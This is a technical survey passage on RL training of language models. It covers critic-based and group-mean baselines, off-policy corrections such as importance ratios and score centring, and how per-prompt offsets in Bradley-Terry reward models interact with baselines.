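Next they trained the critic on the final score, as VC-PPO does. With the earlier bootstrapped target, explained variance had quickly approached 1 while policy training remained unstable. The critic was predicting a target built from its own earlier output, so high explained variance was little evidence that it predicted actual scores well.

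They then stopped whitening the advantages, which left the training score about the same and improved accuracy on AIME 2025. Finally, they compared settings of λ for the policy. With λ fixed at 0.99, the policy learned the training set fastest, but its AIME accuracy peaked early and then declined. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The length-dependent rule with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise.

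The complete recipe, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), samples one answer per prompt. In the larger tests, the group method sampled 16 answers per prompt and used the group mean as the baseline, without dividing by the standard deviation. A critic-based comparison method used BPCO's critic target and length-dependent λ but not its restricted predictions or unwhitened advantages.

| Model and training data | BPCO against the group method |
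|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, 40,300 mathematics problems | Better in training and on AIME 2025 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 17,000 mathematics problems | Better on AIME 2025 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, same problems | About equal on AIME 2025 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, open-ended prompts graded against rubrics | Faster, with similar final scores |

Qi and colleagues gave the methods equal numbers of answers per iteration, but did not count the memory and computation that the critic needs. The group method sampled 16 answers per prompt, so it used only a sixteenth as many different prompts in each iteration. BPCO's lead over the group method may therefore come partly from its wider range of prompts. That range cannot explain its lead over the other critic-based recipe, which also sampled one answer per prompt.

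### Critics that see the answer

The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the policy doesn't have. Qi and colleagues gave it the reference answer to each problem. This sped up training on both the small test set and the 40,300 problems. AIME accuracy peaked and fell sooner with the small set, but was higher with the 40,300 problems. Giving the critic the grading rubric for open-ended prompts raised explained variance but not the policy's scores.

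Venkatraman and colleagues studied such privileged critics more systematically. At λ = 1, giving the critic extra information leaves the average gradient unchanged if that information meets Williams's condition. A reference answer meets it, and so do the other answers in the group and their scores, but feedback on the answer being evaluated does not.

The experiments all used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with λ = 1, so any benefit had to come from a less noisy gradient. They compared a privileged critic with an ordinary critic and, when there was more than one answer per prompt, with the group mean as well. Each node in the table has eight H200 GPUs.

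| Task | Answers per prompt | Extra information for the critic | Nodes with group mean | Nodes with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, short puzzles | 1 or 8 | The right answer | 2 | 4 |
| CodeIO, predicting programs' inputs or outputs | 4 | The other three answers and their scores | 3 | 5 |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | The solved grid | 4 | 6 |

(The two-node figure is for groups of eight.)

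The privileged critic ended with the highest training score in all four settings. Its gain over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku. To judge a half-filled grid, the ordinary critic has to work out much of the puzzle, whereas the privileged critic can compare the grid with the solution. On CodeIO, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group-mean baseline.

These results are averages over two or three random seeds, measured on the training tasks. The group-mean runs used as many answers as the critic runs but two fewer nodes, or between half and two-thirds of the hardware. The comparison between the ordinary and privileged critics is stronger because their hardware was identical.

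On Reasoning Gym, lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 also substantially improved the results of both kinds of critic. At that value, the final score keeps 40 percent of its weight over 8,192 tokens. A search that tried only 0.95, 0.99 and 1 would have missed this improvement.

### TETHER

A new critic can be worse than a group mean, and a trained one can be better. TETHER, also from Venkatraman and colleagues, mixes the two:

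b_t = (1 − ρ) · (mean score of the other answers) + ρ · V(s_t)

The weight ρ starts at zero. After each batch, the program finds the value of ρ that would have predicted the batch's scores with the least squared error and moves its running average of ρ slightly towards that value. It applies the new average only to the next batch, so no answer's score affects its own baseline.

A mixture of the group mean and the critic can be more accurate than either alone. If the group mean typically misses the true value by 0.2 and the critic by 0.1, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight ρ on the critic is 0.8, and the mixture misses by about 0.09. This ρ minimises the error in predicting the score, not the variance of the gradient. EVPO, by Pan and colleagues, uses only the critic when the critic's explained variance is positive and only the group mean otherwise.

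TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested, including the formal mathematics set MiniF2F with Qwen3.5-4B. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku. ρ also settled at its highest value on Sudoku, which seems odd because the ordinary critic did worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the critic was poor early in training, which slowed the policy's progress, and became accurate too late for the policy to catch up. TETHER used the same two extra nodes as the other critic runs.

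### Single answers in asynchronous training

Sampling answers in groups has another drawback when some answers take much longer than others. A coding agent may finish one attempt in minutes and need an hour for the next, and the program can't compute the group mean until the slowest attempt is done. Meanwhile the policy keeps changing, so the finished attempts go out of date.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, sample one attempt per prompt and train on each as it arrives. Their method, SAO, uses a critic for the baseline. They pretrain the critic on a large set of answers, then update it twice for every policy update. They freeze its attention layers, which caused most of the instability in its gradients. To handle outdated data, SAO ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated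 them.

An agent's record also contains text that the policy did not write, such as the output of a program it ran. SAO skips this text when it computes the temporal-difference error, going from the last token of one action to the first token of the next. A 5,000-token tool output therefore doesn't multiply the weight of later rewards by λ^5000. The next value prediction still depends on what the tool returned, so luck in the result still affects the advantage estimate.

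Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve mathematics problems with Python and, separately, to fix bugs in software. The mathematics model first learned from worked examples. The GRPO runs in the table used SAO's rule for outdated tokens because ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps.

| | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT, November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
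| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| GRPO | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

SAO leads GRPO by about 4 points in mathematics and 2.8 in software repair. The mathematics runs diverged only after about 400 steps. Both methods trained on batches of 128 attempts, with SAO making one attempt at each of 128 prompts and GRPO making eight at each of 16. The comparison does not equalise computation, because SAO also pretrains its critic and updates it twice per batch. Hou and colleagues do not report total computation for either method.

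They also removed or replaced parts of SAO.

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per batch | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All critic layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Mean of each prompt's last eight scores, no critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

A wide range of prompts is not enough on its own. The version in the last row had one and also used single attempts, but it ended close to the model's level before reinforcement learning. Xu and Ding's history for each prompt worked better, perhaps because it started from eight answers and discounted old scores. VAPO's row is weaker evidence about its critic, because that run lacked the rule for outdated tokens and collapsed after about 90 steps.

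In another test, all the tokens within each of the agent's turns had the same advantage. After 400 steps, the best score on AIME 2025 was 87.3, compared with 89.8 when each token had its own advantage. At least for tasks like these, the benefit of assigning credit to individual tokens outweighed the extra noise in the predictions.

A critic can also adapt when the scoring changes. Hou and colleagues rewarded a model for one writing style and then switched the preferred style twice. SAO recovered faster than a version that used the mean of the last 128 scores as its baseline, which lagged behind each switch.

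The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO to train it on agent tasks. *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up that combines the critic's bootstrapped estimates with comparisons within a group, gives every method the same number of accelerators in its coding experiments. This is a fairer way to judge whether a critic is worth the compute it uses than giving every method the same number of answers.

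## Baselines when the data come from another policy

The proof that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged applies only when the policy being trained sampled the answers. If another policy sampled them, the log-probability gradients may not average to zero, so a constant baseline can change the average update and even reverse its direction.

### Where mismatched samples come from

Large training runs usually generate answers and update the policy at the same time, on separate hardware. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) note in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* that generation often lags behind, so the updates use answers from older policies. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) add in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that a single long answer can contain text from several versions of the policy. Developers may also want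 to use each answer for several updates, because generating and grading answers takes a lot of resources.

Samples can be off-policy even when the parameters are up to date. The engine that generates the answers often stores numbers at lower precision than the engine that computes the gradients, or adds them in a different order, so the same parameters give slightly different token probabilities. For example, in one 4-bit format that Marek and Ryabinin mention, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. Below, "the sampler" means the policy that generated the answers, whether its parameters are out of date or only its arithmetic differs.

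### What the importance ratio corrects

The standard correction multiplies each update by the importance ratio, ρ = π(a | s) / μ(a | s), where π is the trained policy and μ is the sampler. An action that the trained policy picks twice as often as the sampler therefore counts double. Averaged over the sampler's actions, the update becomes

Σ_a μ(a | s) · ρ · (r − b) · g(a) = Σ_a π(a | s) · (r − b) · g(a)

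The right-hand side is an average over the trained policy's own actions, so a constant b drops out as usual. (This requires the sampler to give some probability to every action that the trained policy might take.)

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so a few answers can dominate the batch. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the product is about 21,000 if every token has a ratio of 1.01, and about 0.00004 if every token has a ratio of 0.99.

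Many programs therefore give each token its own ratio. This corrects for the choice of that token, but not for the tokens before or after it. Han and Hu show that per-token ratios give the gradient of a substitute objective, in which the partial answers and their continuations both come from the sampler. A small step that improves this objective makes the policy better than the sampler, but if the sampler was worse than the trained policy to begin with, the update can still make the trained policy worse.

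### Truncation, masking and clipping

Even a single token's ratio can be very large. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the trained policy gives it 0.1, the ratio is 100. Programs limit the ratio in several ways:

- Truncation replaces any ratio above a cap C with C.
- Masking drops tokens whose ratio is outside a chosen range.
- Ratio clipping moves a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε to the nearer end of that range.

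PPO's clipping also depends on the sign of the advantage A. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

PPO drops a token from the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction the update would push it. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing when its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage stops when its ratio falls below 1 − ε. All other tokens keep their full ratio.

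The earlier two-action example shows how these limits affect the baseline. The policy chose the action with reward 11 with probability 0.8 and the action with reward 10 with probability 0.2. The log-probability gradients were 0.2 and −0.8, and the true gradient was +0.16. Suppose now that a sampler picked each action half the time, so the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4.

| Treatment of the ratio | Average update, baseline 0 | Baseline 10.5 | Baseline 12 |
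|---|---|---|---|
| Full ratio | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| Truncation at 1 | −0.50 | +0.13 | +0.22 |
| Ratio clipping, 0.8 to 1.2 | −1.88 | +0.22 | +0.52 |
| Masking outside 0.5 to 2 | +1.76 | +0.08 | −0.16 |
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | −1.60 | 0 | −0.16 |
| No ratio | −2.90 | +0.25 | +0.70 |

Only the full importance ratio gives the same average update for every baseline. Suppose the sampler chooses equally between two actions that score 11 and 10, and the current policy picks the better one with probability 0.8. Truncating the ratio at 1 reduces the better action's weight from 1.6 to 1. Without a baseline, the average update to that action's logit is then 0.5 × 1 × 11 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 × 0.8 = −0.5, which makes the better action less likely. Subtracting the sampler's average score, 10.5, changes the update to +0.13, close to the true gradient of +0.16.

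In PPO, the baseline also affects which updates clipping removes. Suppose the probability of an action with reward 11 has already risen past the clipping limit, and the probability of an action with reward 10 has already fallen past it. With a baseline of 10.5, clipping removes both updates, so the policy stays where it is. With a baseline of 0, both advantages are positive, so clipping removes the update for the first action but keeps the update that makes the second more likely.

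### The update as a covariance plus an error

Han and Hu extend the covariance form of the policy gradient to these limited ratios. Let f(ρ) be the limited ratio and h = f(ρ) · g the weighted gradient. Over the sampler's actions,

E[r · h] = Cov(r, h) + E[r] · E[h]

With the full ratio, h averages to zero, so the last term disappears. With truncation at 1, h averages to 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.32 = −0.06, so the last term is 10.5 × (−0.06) = −0.63. Adding the covariance of +0.13 gives −0.5. Adding 100 to both scores would change the last term to −6.63 and leave the covariance at +0.13.

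Han and Hu therefore propose estimating the covariance itself, which equals the true gradient when the ratio is not limited or the two policies match. Otherwise, the covariance still contains the error from limiting the ratio, which is why the example gives 0.13 instead of 0.16.

A program can estimate the covariance by subtracting the mean from either factor. The familiar baseline subtracts the mean score. Score centring, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced in September 2026, subtracts the mean weighted gradient instead. The "score" in its name is the statistical term for the log-probability gradient. In the example, score centring changes the weighted gradients from 0.2 and −0.32 to 0.26 and −0.26, and the average update is then +0.13 for every constant baseline.

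### Whole answers and single tokens

Whether score centring adds anything to a group mean depends on how the program applies the ratio. With one ratio per answer, each prompt has a single mean weighted gradient. The scores minus their group mean sum to zero, so subtracting that mean gradient from every answer's weighted gradient doesn't change the update. Han and Hu conclude that the group mean is enough in this case. The program can then skip computing the mean gradient, which would require a sum over all possible answers.

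When each token has its own ratio, the mean weighted gradient varies between partial answers, so a single group mean cannot cancel all the terms. Suppose a prompt's average score is 0.5, but answers with a good opening average 0.9 and those with a bad opening average 0.1. Subtracting the group mean still leaves an average of +0.4 after the good opening and −0.4 after the bad one. Each of these averages multiplies the nonzero mean gradient for its opening, which biases the update. Han and Hu therefore recommend score centring whenever a program limits per-token ratios, whether or not it also subtracts a group mean.

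A critic could also remove this bias if it exactly predicted the sampler's average score from each partial answer, because subtracting its predictions would leave an average of zero everywhere. Score centring gives the same average update without a critic, because summing over the vocabulary gives the mean gradient for one token.

Storing the sampler's full distribution at every token would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens each. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens and fill in the rest from the trained policy, rescaled to match. This approximation worked as well as the full distribution in their tests, and training took at most 1 percent longer.

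### Drift towards the sampler

Marek and Ryabinin call the unwanted term drift. Without a ratio, the mean log-probability gradient over the sampler's tokens is the direction supervised learning would move the policy to make it imitate the sampler. A positive average score therefore moves the policy towards the sampler, and a negative one moves it away. In the two-action case with no ratio and no baseline, the update of −2.9 lowers the probability of the better action from 0.8 towards the sampler's 0.5.

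Imitating a fixed model does little harm, because training settles once the policy matches it. But a low-precision sampler is a distorted copy of the trained policy, and the program recopies it after every update. Each update moves the policy towards the distorted copy, and the next copy distorts it again. Marek and Ryabinin argue that this feedback explains why small numerical differences can make reinforcement learning collapse, while supervised learning on another model's text is stable.

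Tests of the idea used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems, with the group mean as the baseline throughout. With an 8-bit sampler, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58 percent training accuracy. When the stored attention values were also reduced to 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centring reached 52 percent and truncation 51 percent. With the coarsest sampler, score centring reached 30 percent, truncation 12 percent, and every other method less than 5 percent. Score centring uses no ratio, so these results are good evidence that drift causes the collapse. The mismatch was deliberately severe and the answers were short, as a stand-in for longer training with smaller errors.

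Score centring does not fully correct for stale data. It removes the drift, but the covariance is still computed from the sampler's choices, and the importance ratio partly corrects for that. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B with a sampler refreshed only every 64 steps, score centring combined with truncation or masking did better than score centring alone.

In *Regularized Score Centering*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) point to an error that neither method removes. A token's advantage still depends on how the sampler would have finished the answer. If the sampler usually failed with a proof technique that the trained policy has since learned to use, choosing that technique is still scored as a mistake. They add a penalty that keeps the policy's next-token probabilities close to the sampler's. This also pulls the policy towards the sampler, but the developer sets the strength of the pull, and it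 doesn't depend on the average score.

With truncation, the penalised method scored highest on all six agent tasks. On AppWorld, it scored 14.3 percent higher than score centring with or without truncation. On BabyAI, it scored 9.9 times as high as the next-best method, though the ratio may be that large partly because the next-best method scored very low.

### The baseline with the least variance

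Once the program uses full ratios or score centring, the baseline again affects only the noise. Han and Hu derive the constant that minimises it:

b* = E[r · ‖D‖²] / E[‖D‖²]

D is the sum of an answer's weighted gradients, after centring, and the averages are taken over the sampler's answers to one prompt. The formula has the same form as the on-policy one, except that the weights now include the ratios. With full ratios in the two-action case, the squared weighted gradients are 1.6² × 0.04 and 0.4² × 0.64, both equal to 0.1024. The best baseline is therefore 10.5, compared with 10.2 when the samples come from the trained policy. With the 10.5 baseline, each action gives a gradient estimate of exactly 0.16.

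Han and Hu expect the best baseline to be above the mean score in practice, arguing that longer answers have larger gradients and tend to score higher. Earlier findings make this doubtful as a general rule. Li and colleagues found that longer answers within a group can have smaller gradient norms, and Liu and colleagues saw wrong answers grow longer under GRPO. A developer would have to measure how answer length relates to gradient size and score on their own task.

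The baseline matters differently when a program uses neither importance ratios nor score centring. In that case, the evidence favours a baseline below the mean when the data are stale.

### AsymRE

In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied the plain update (r − V) · g on a sampler's answers, without any ratio. They call the method AsymRE and treat the baseline V as a setting to tune. As before, lowering V shifts the emphasis from bad answers to good ones. Their intuition is that a policy learns little from another policy's failures, since it may be unlikely to make the same mistakes.

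For a softmax policy with one parameter per answer, the average change in the parameter for answer y is proportional to

μ(y) · (r(y) − V) − (V_μ − V) · π(y)

where V_μ is the sampler's average score. If V is below V_μ, the second term works as a brake, because it grows as the policy gives y more probability. Training then settles on a mixture of answers. At V = V_μ the brake disappears, and the policy goes on shifting probability to whichever answer has the largest μ(y) · (r(y) − V). Above V_μ the second term reinforces whatever the policy already favours, so the result depends on where training starts.

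When the baseline V equals the sampler's average score V_μ, the policy can settle on an action because it is common, even if another action scores higher. Suppose the sampler picks actions scoring 1, 0.7 and 0 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so the average is 0.52. The table applies the theorem of Arnal and colleagues to this example. In each round, the policy trains on data from a fixed sampler until it settles, then becomes the next round's sampler.

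| Baseline | Probabilities after one round | Average score after one round | Round in which the best action overtakes the 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.13, 0.67, 0.20 | 0.60 | 12 |
| 0 | 0.19, 0.81, 0 | 0.76 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.11, 0.89, 0 | 0.73 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.70 | Never |
| 0.52 (sampler's average) | 0, 1, 0 | 0.70 | Never |

Arnal and colleagues prove that any baseline below V_μ gives a policy at least as good as the sampler in every round. To reach the best action, the baseline must be below a lower threshold, which is 0.4 in this example. With a baseline of 0.45, the policy improves but permanently loses the best action. A very low baseline avoids this loss but slows learning.

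The experiment with 100 actions followed the same pattern. The sampler's average reward was about 0.54. Over 40 rounds of 500 steps, baselines of 0.5 or less led to better policies than baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, and any baseline at or above the average left the policy stuck on a single poor action.

### Collapse at the group mean

Arnal and colleagues set the baseline to the group mean plus a shift δV when training language models. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, mainly on the MATH problems, with eight answers per prompt. Right answers scored 1 and wrong answers scored −1, and they updated the sampler only every 250 steps. Training accuracy tended to rise as δV approached zero from below. When δV was zero or higher, both training and test accuracy collapsed, sooner at larger shifts.

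In a repeat with Llama 8B, all seven runs with δV = 0 collapsed, while training with δV = −0.1 was stable. Arnal and colleagues suggest a shift of about −0.1, which would be −0.05 if scores ran from 0 to 1. They also found that AsymRE learned faster than GRPO and reached higher accuracy, but they say firm conclusions need larger tests. The collapse occurred in training on very stale answers without importance ratios or clipping, so it isn't evidence that the group mean fails in ordinary GRPO training.

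Later papers write the shift differently. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) subtracts a positive number β from the group mean, which is equivalent to a negative δV. Decugis and colleagues add their shift δ to the mean, as in the original, but give the recommended value as +0.01, which would put the baseline just above the mean, on the side where training collapsed.

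### The shift as imitation

With a baseline of the group mean minus β, each answer's loss splits into two parts:

−(r − mean + β) · log π(y) = −(r − mean) · log π(y) − β · log π(y)

The last term is the supervised learning loss on the sampler's answers, weighted by β. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* therefore interprets AsymRE as ordinary REINFORCE plus imitation of an older policy. The imitation term treats right and wrong answers alike, so every answer in a tied group gets an advantage of +β, even if all of them are wrong.

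This pull is the drift that score centring removes, so the two lines of work seem to disagree about whether the pull helps. Marek and Ryabinin compared baselines on Qwen3-1.7B with an arithmetic puzzle, after slightly changing the sampler's parameters. When the sampler followed the policy, a baseline of zero with scores of 1 and 0 was the least stable and the group mean was the most stable. When the sampler stayed fixed for the whole run, only the zero baseline was stable.

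The difference probably comes from the sampler. An older version of the policy stays fixed between refreshes, so pulling the current policy towards it limits how far the policy can move. A numerically distorted copy changes along with the policy, and pulling the policy towards that copy adds the same error at every step. The argument for a lower baseline therefore applies to stale answers but not to numerical mismatch.

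### The shift as pessimism

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask when an update on a sampler's answers leaves the best policy where it is. They prove that it can do so only with whole-answer ratios, or with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy and one particular baseline. The penalised score is

r − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where β is now the strength of the penalty. At the policy that maximises its average, the penalised score is the same for every answer. Subtracting that common value makes every advantage zero, so it no longer matters which policy wrote the answers.

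In the two-action case, if the sampler is also the reference and β is 0.72, the best policy has probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and both actions have a penalised score of 10.66. A baseline of 10.66 leaves this policy unchanged. With a baseline of 10, both actions have an advantage of +0.66, and the average update is 0.66 × (−0.3) ≈ −0.2, which moves the policy back towards the sampler.

Cao and colleagues equate this effect of a lower baseline with pessimism, a principle for learning from fixed data. A pessimistic learner avoids actions that the data rarely contain, because it could easily overestimate them. Without the lower baseline, their guarantee requires data that cover every policy the learner might consider. Lowering the baseline greatly weakens this requirement, and the learner then does about as well as any single policy that the data cover well.

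### Doubts about relying on the baseline

A small shift does not guarantee stability. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that the baseline must in general be as low as the lowest score, so that no answer has a negative advantage. With right-or-wrong scores, the policy would then learn only from right answers, and the paper warns that choosing a baseline for stability can reduce performance. Arnal and colleagues' shift of −0.1 is far smaller than this requires and leaves most wrong answers with negative advantages, so the support for it comes from experiments.

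*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) tested a version of AsymRE with normalised advantages on Qwen3-8B-Base. In one setting, average pass@1 rose about 2 points from 46.4, but the gains were inconsistent across benchmarks. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) notes that, with right-or-wrong scores, AsymRE is closely related to scaling down the negative advantages. A developer could therefore get much the same effect by scaling down those advantages and keeping the group mean as the baseline.

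## Scores from reward models trained on comparisons

A baseline shift of −0.1 has a clear meaning when right answers score 1 and wrong ones −1. Scores for helpfulness or writing quality have no such fixed range. They usually come from a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Those choices show only how far apart the scores of two answers to the same prompt should be.

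### Fitting scores to choices

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this model gives each item i a positive strength p_i, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Writing each strength as e^r gives

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the sigmoid function and r is the score. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer wins 62 percent of the time if its score is 0.5 higher and 88 percent of the time if it is 2 higher.

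Training adjusts the network to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer that people preferred and y_l the one they rejected. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. A 6-billion-parameter language model, with a last layer that outputs a single number, learned to predict which answer in each pair the labellers preferred.

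### Why each prompt's zero point is arbitrary

Take any fitted reward model and add a number C(x) to its scores, where C may differ between prompts but not between answers to the same prompt. The difference inside the loss becomes

[r(x, y_w) + C(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + C(x)] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

Both answers in every training pair belong to the same prompt, so C(x) always cancels and the loss stays exactly the same.

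Suppose a reward model gives an answer to one prompt a score of 2.0 and an answer to another prompt a score of 1.5. If we add 1 to every score on the second prompt, the model fits the comparisons equally well, but the second answer now scores higher, 2.5 to 2.0, so the comparisons don't determine which of the two answers is better.

Chess players' ratings share one zero point because chains of games link almost any two players in a league, but no comparison links answers to different prompts. Any difference in score level between prompts therefore comes from the network's architecture, its starting weights and the way training regularises it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the classical theory doesn't carry over directly, because a single network has to score all prompts and answers. Using one network may make scores partly comparable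 between prompts, although the loss doesn't enforce this. For example, a network that has learned to mark down rude answers may do so by a similar amount for every prompt.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran into the problem when they combined several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores. If one model's scores on a prompt are all 10 lower than the others', the minimum always comes from that model. Their solution was to penalise the sum of the two scores in each pair, so that training maximises the average of

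log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) − η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²

with a small positive η. (The paper prints a plus sign before η, which would push the sums away from zero.) The penalty pulls the zero point towards the midpoint of each training pair. This gives all the reward models the same convention, but it does not make prompts comparable, since two excellent answers to one prompt and two poor answers to another both end up centred on zero.

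### Which baselines remove the offset

If the baseline is the mean score of several answers to the same prompt, it contains the same offset C(x) as each score, so subtracting it cancels the offset. The mean of a whole batch contains only the average of the offsets, so subtracting it generally doesn't cancel each prompt's own offset. The table shows the eight scores from the first section with 1 added to all four scores on the hard prompt, which raises the batch mean from 0.5625 to 1.0625.

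| Score minus batch mean | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, original scores | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.34 | +0.14 |
| Easy prompt, after the offset | −0.16 | −0.26 | −0.16 | −0.36 |
| Hard prompt, original scores | +0.14 | −0.36 | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Hard prompt, after the offset | +0.64 | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.14 |

Seven of the eight advantages change sign, although the two sets of scores imply identical preferences. All eight advantages stay the same when the baseline is each prompt's own mean score.

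On fresh samples, each prompt's offset averages out of the gradient even with a global baseline, but it adds noise, which the average squared advantage roughly measures. If scores for answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the offsets have a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, the average squared advantage is 0.25 with the exact state value as the baseline and 4.25 with a global baseline.

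A critic sees the prompt, so it can learn C(x), but this takes time. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that PPO can make different updates for two reward models that differ only in their offsets, if the critic starts from the same weights in both cases. PPO also clips according to the sign of the advantage, so a critic that has not yet learned the offset can change which updates survive. (InstructGPT's critic started from the reward model's own weights, so it may have begun with part of the offset already in place.)

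### Demonstrations and stored answers as reference points

Before reinforcement learning, InstructGPT's developers shifted the reward model's scores by a constant so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* justifies this on the grounds that shifting all the scores equally doesn't change the reward model's loss. However, one constant can't correct offsets that vary between prompts. If the demonstration for one prompt scores 3 and the demonstration for another scores −1, subtracting their mean leaves them at +2 and −2, even though labellers wrote both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still suggests subtracting a running mean, which has the same limitation.

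Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, use a separate reference for each prompt. Before training starts, the program samples k answers to every prompt from the initial model and stores their scores. During training it replaces the raw score with

r(x, y) − (1/k) · Σ_j r(x, y_j)

where y_1 to y_k are the stored answers. Their scores contain C(x), so the offset cancels. The program then passes the result to PPO, whose critic only has to learn how much the policy has improved on the initial model.

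Storing more answers makes the reference less noisy, but the reference stays fixed, so the policy's scores rise further above it as training proceeds.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 7B. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts of each kind, and people decided the cases where its verdicts were tied or inconsistent. The table gives the share of wins over ordinary PPO minus the share of losses, in percentage points.

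| Stored answers per prompt | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 18.5 | 17.7 |

The paper's main results give 23.0 instead of 18.5 for helpfulness with five answers. It also reports a lead of 28 points on summaries, but the wins, ties and losses behind that figure add up to 103 percent. A separate reward model, UltraRM-13B, preferred the new method's answers to PPO's in only 54.4 percent of dialogues. The evidence for an improvement is therefore fairly good, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

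Shen and colleagues also argue that the subtraction makes training robust to errors in the reward model. But the stored scores do not depend on the policy's new answer, so subtracting them leaves the average gradient unchanged, including the effect of those errors. The gains must come from lower noise, an easier task for the critic or a change of scale.

They did change the scale, multiplying the result by the running mean of the raw scores divided by the running mean of the contrastive scores. This makes the result depend on the arbitrary constant again. If the means are 2 and 0.5, the factor is 4. Adding 10 to all the reward model's scores would raise the factor to 24, and subtracting 4 would make it −4, which would reverse every update.

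*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses σ(r − r_ref) as the reward, where σ is the sigmoid function and r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a judge would prefer the new answer to the reference, so the method is called Preference as Reward (PAR). Fu, Zhao and colleagues compared several such S-shaped functions with and without subtracting the reference score, and the versions that subtracted it consistently won more comparisons. One reference answer per prompt was enough for good results.

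### Pairwise differences

The other answer in a pair can also serve as the reference. Wu and colleagues call their method P3O. It samples two answers to each prompt, and for fresh samples its update is

(1/2) · (r_1 − r_2) · (g_1 − g_2)

where g_1 and g_2 are the answers' log-probability gradients. This is exactly the leave-one-out estimate for a group of two. P3O's contribution is the treatment of older samples. It multiplies the update by both answers' importance ratios and clips the change in the odds between them. Scores enter only through r_1 − r_2, so offsets cancel with clipping as well as without it. The product of two whole-answer ratios can become extreme when answers are long, though.

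On a dialogue task, with policies of 1 and 6 billion parameters, P3O reached higher rewards than PPO at the same distance from the initial model. GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57.0 percent of the time. These results don't isolate the benefit of cancelling offsets, because P3O also drops the critic and treats each answer as a single action. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) argues that treating an answer as a single action, with one reward, makes it hard to credit the important tokens and uses samples inefficiently.

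### Ranks within a group

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, discard the sizes of the gaps as well as the offset. For open-ended tasks, their method, RLRR, ranks the G answers in a group from 1 (best) to G and replaces each score with

(G − rank) / (G − 1)

which is the fraction of the other answers that this one beats. Four answers get 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 whatever their scores were, so neither the offset nor the scale of a prompt has any effect.

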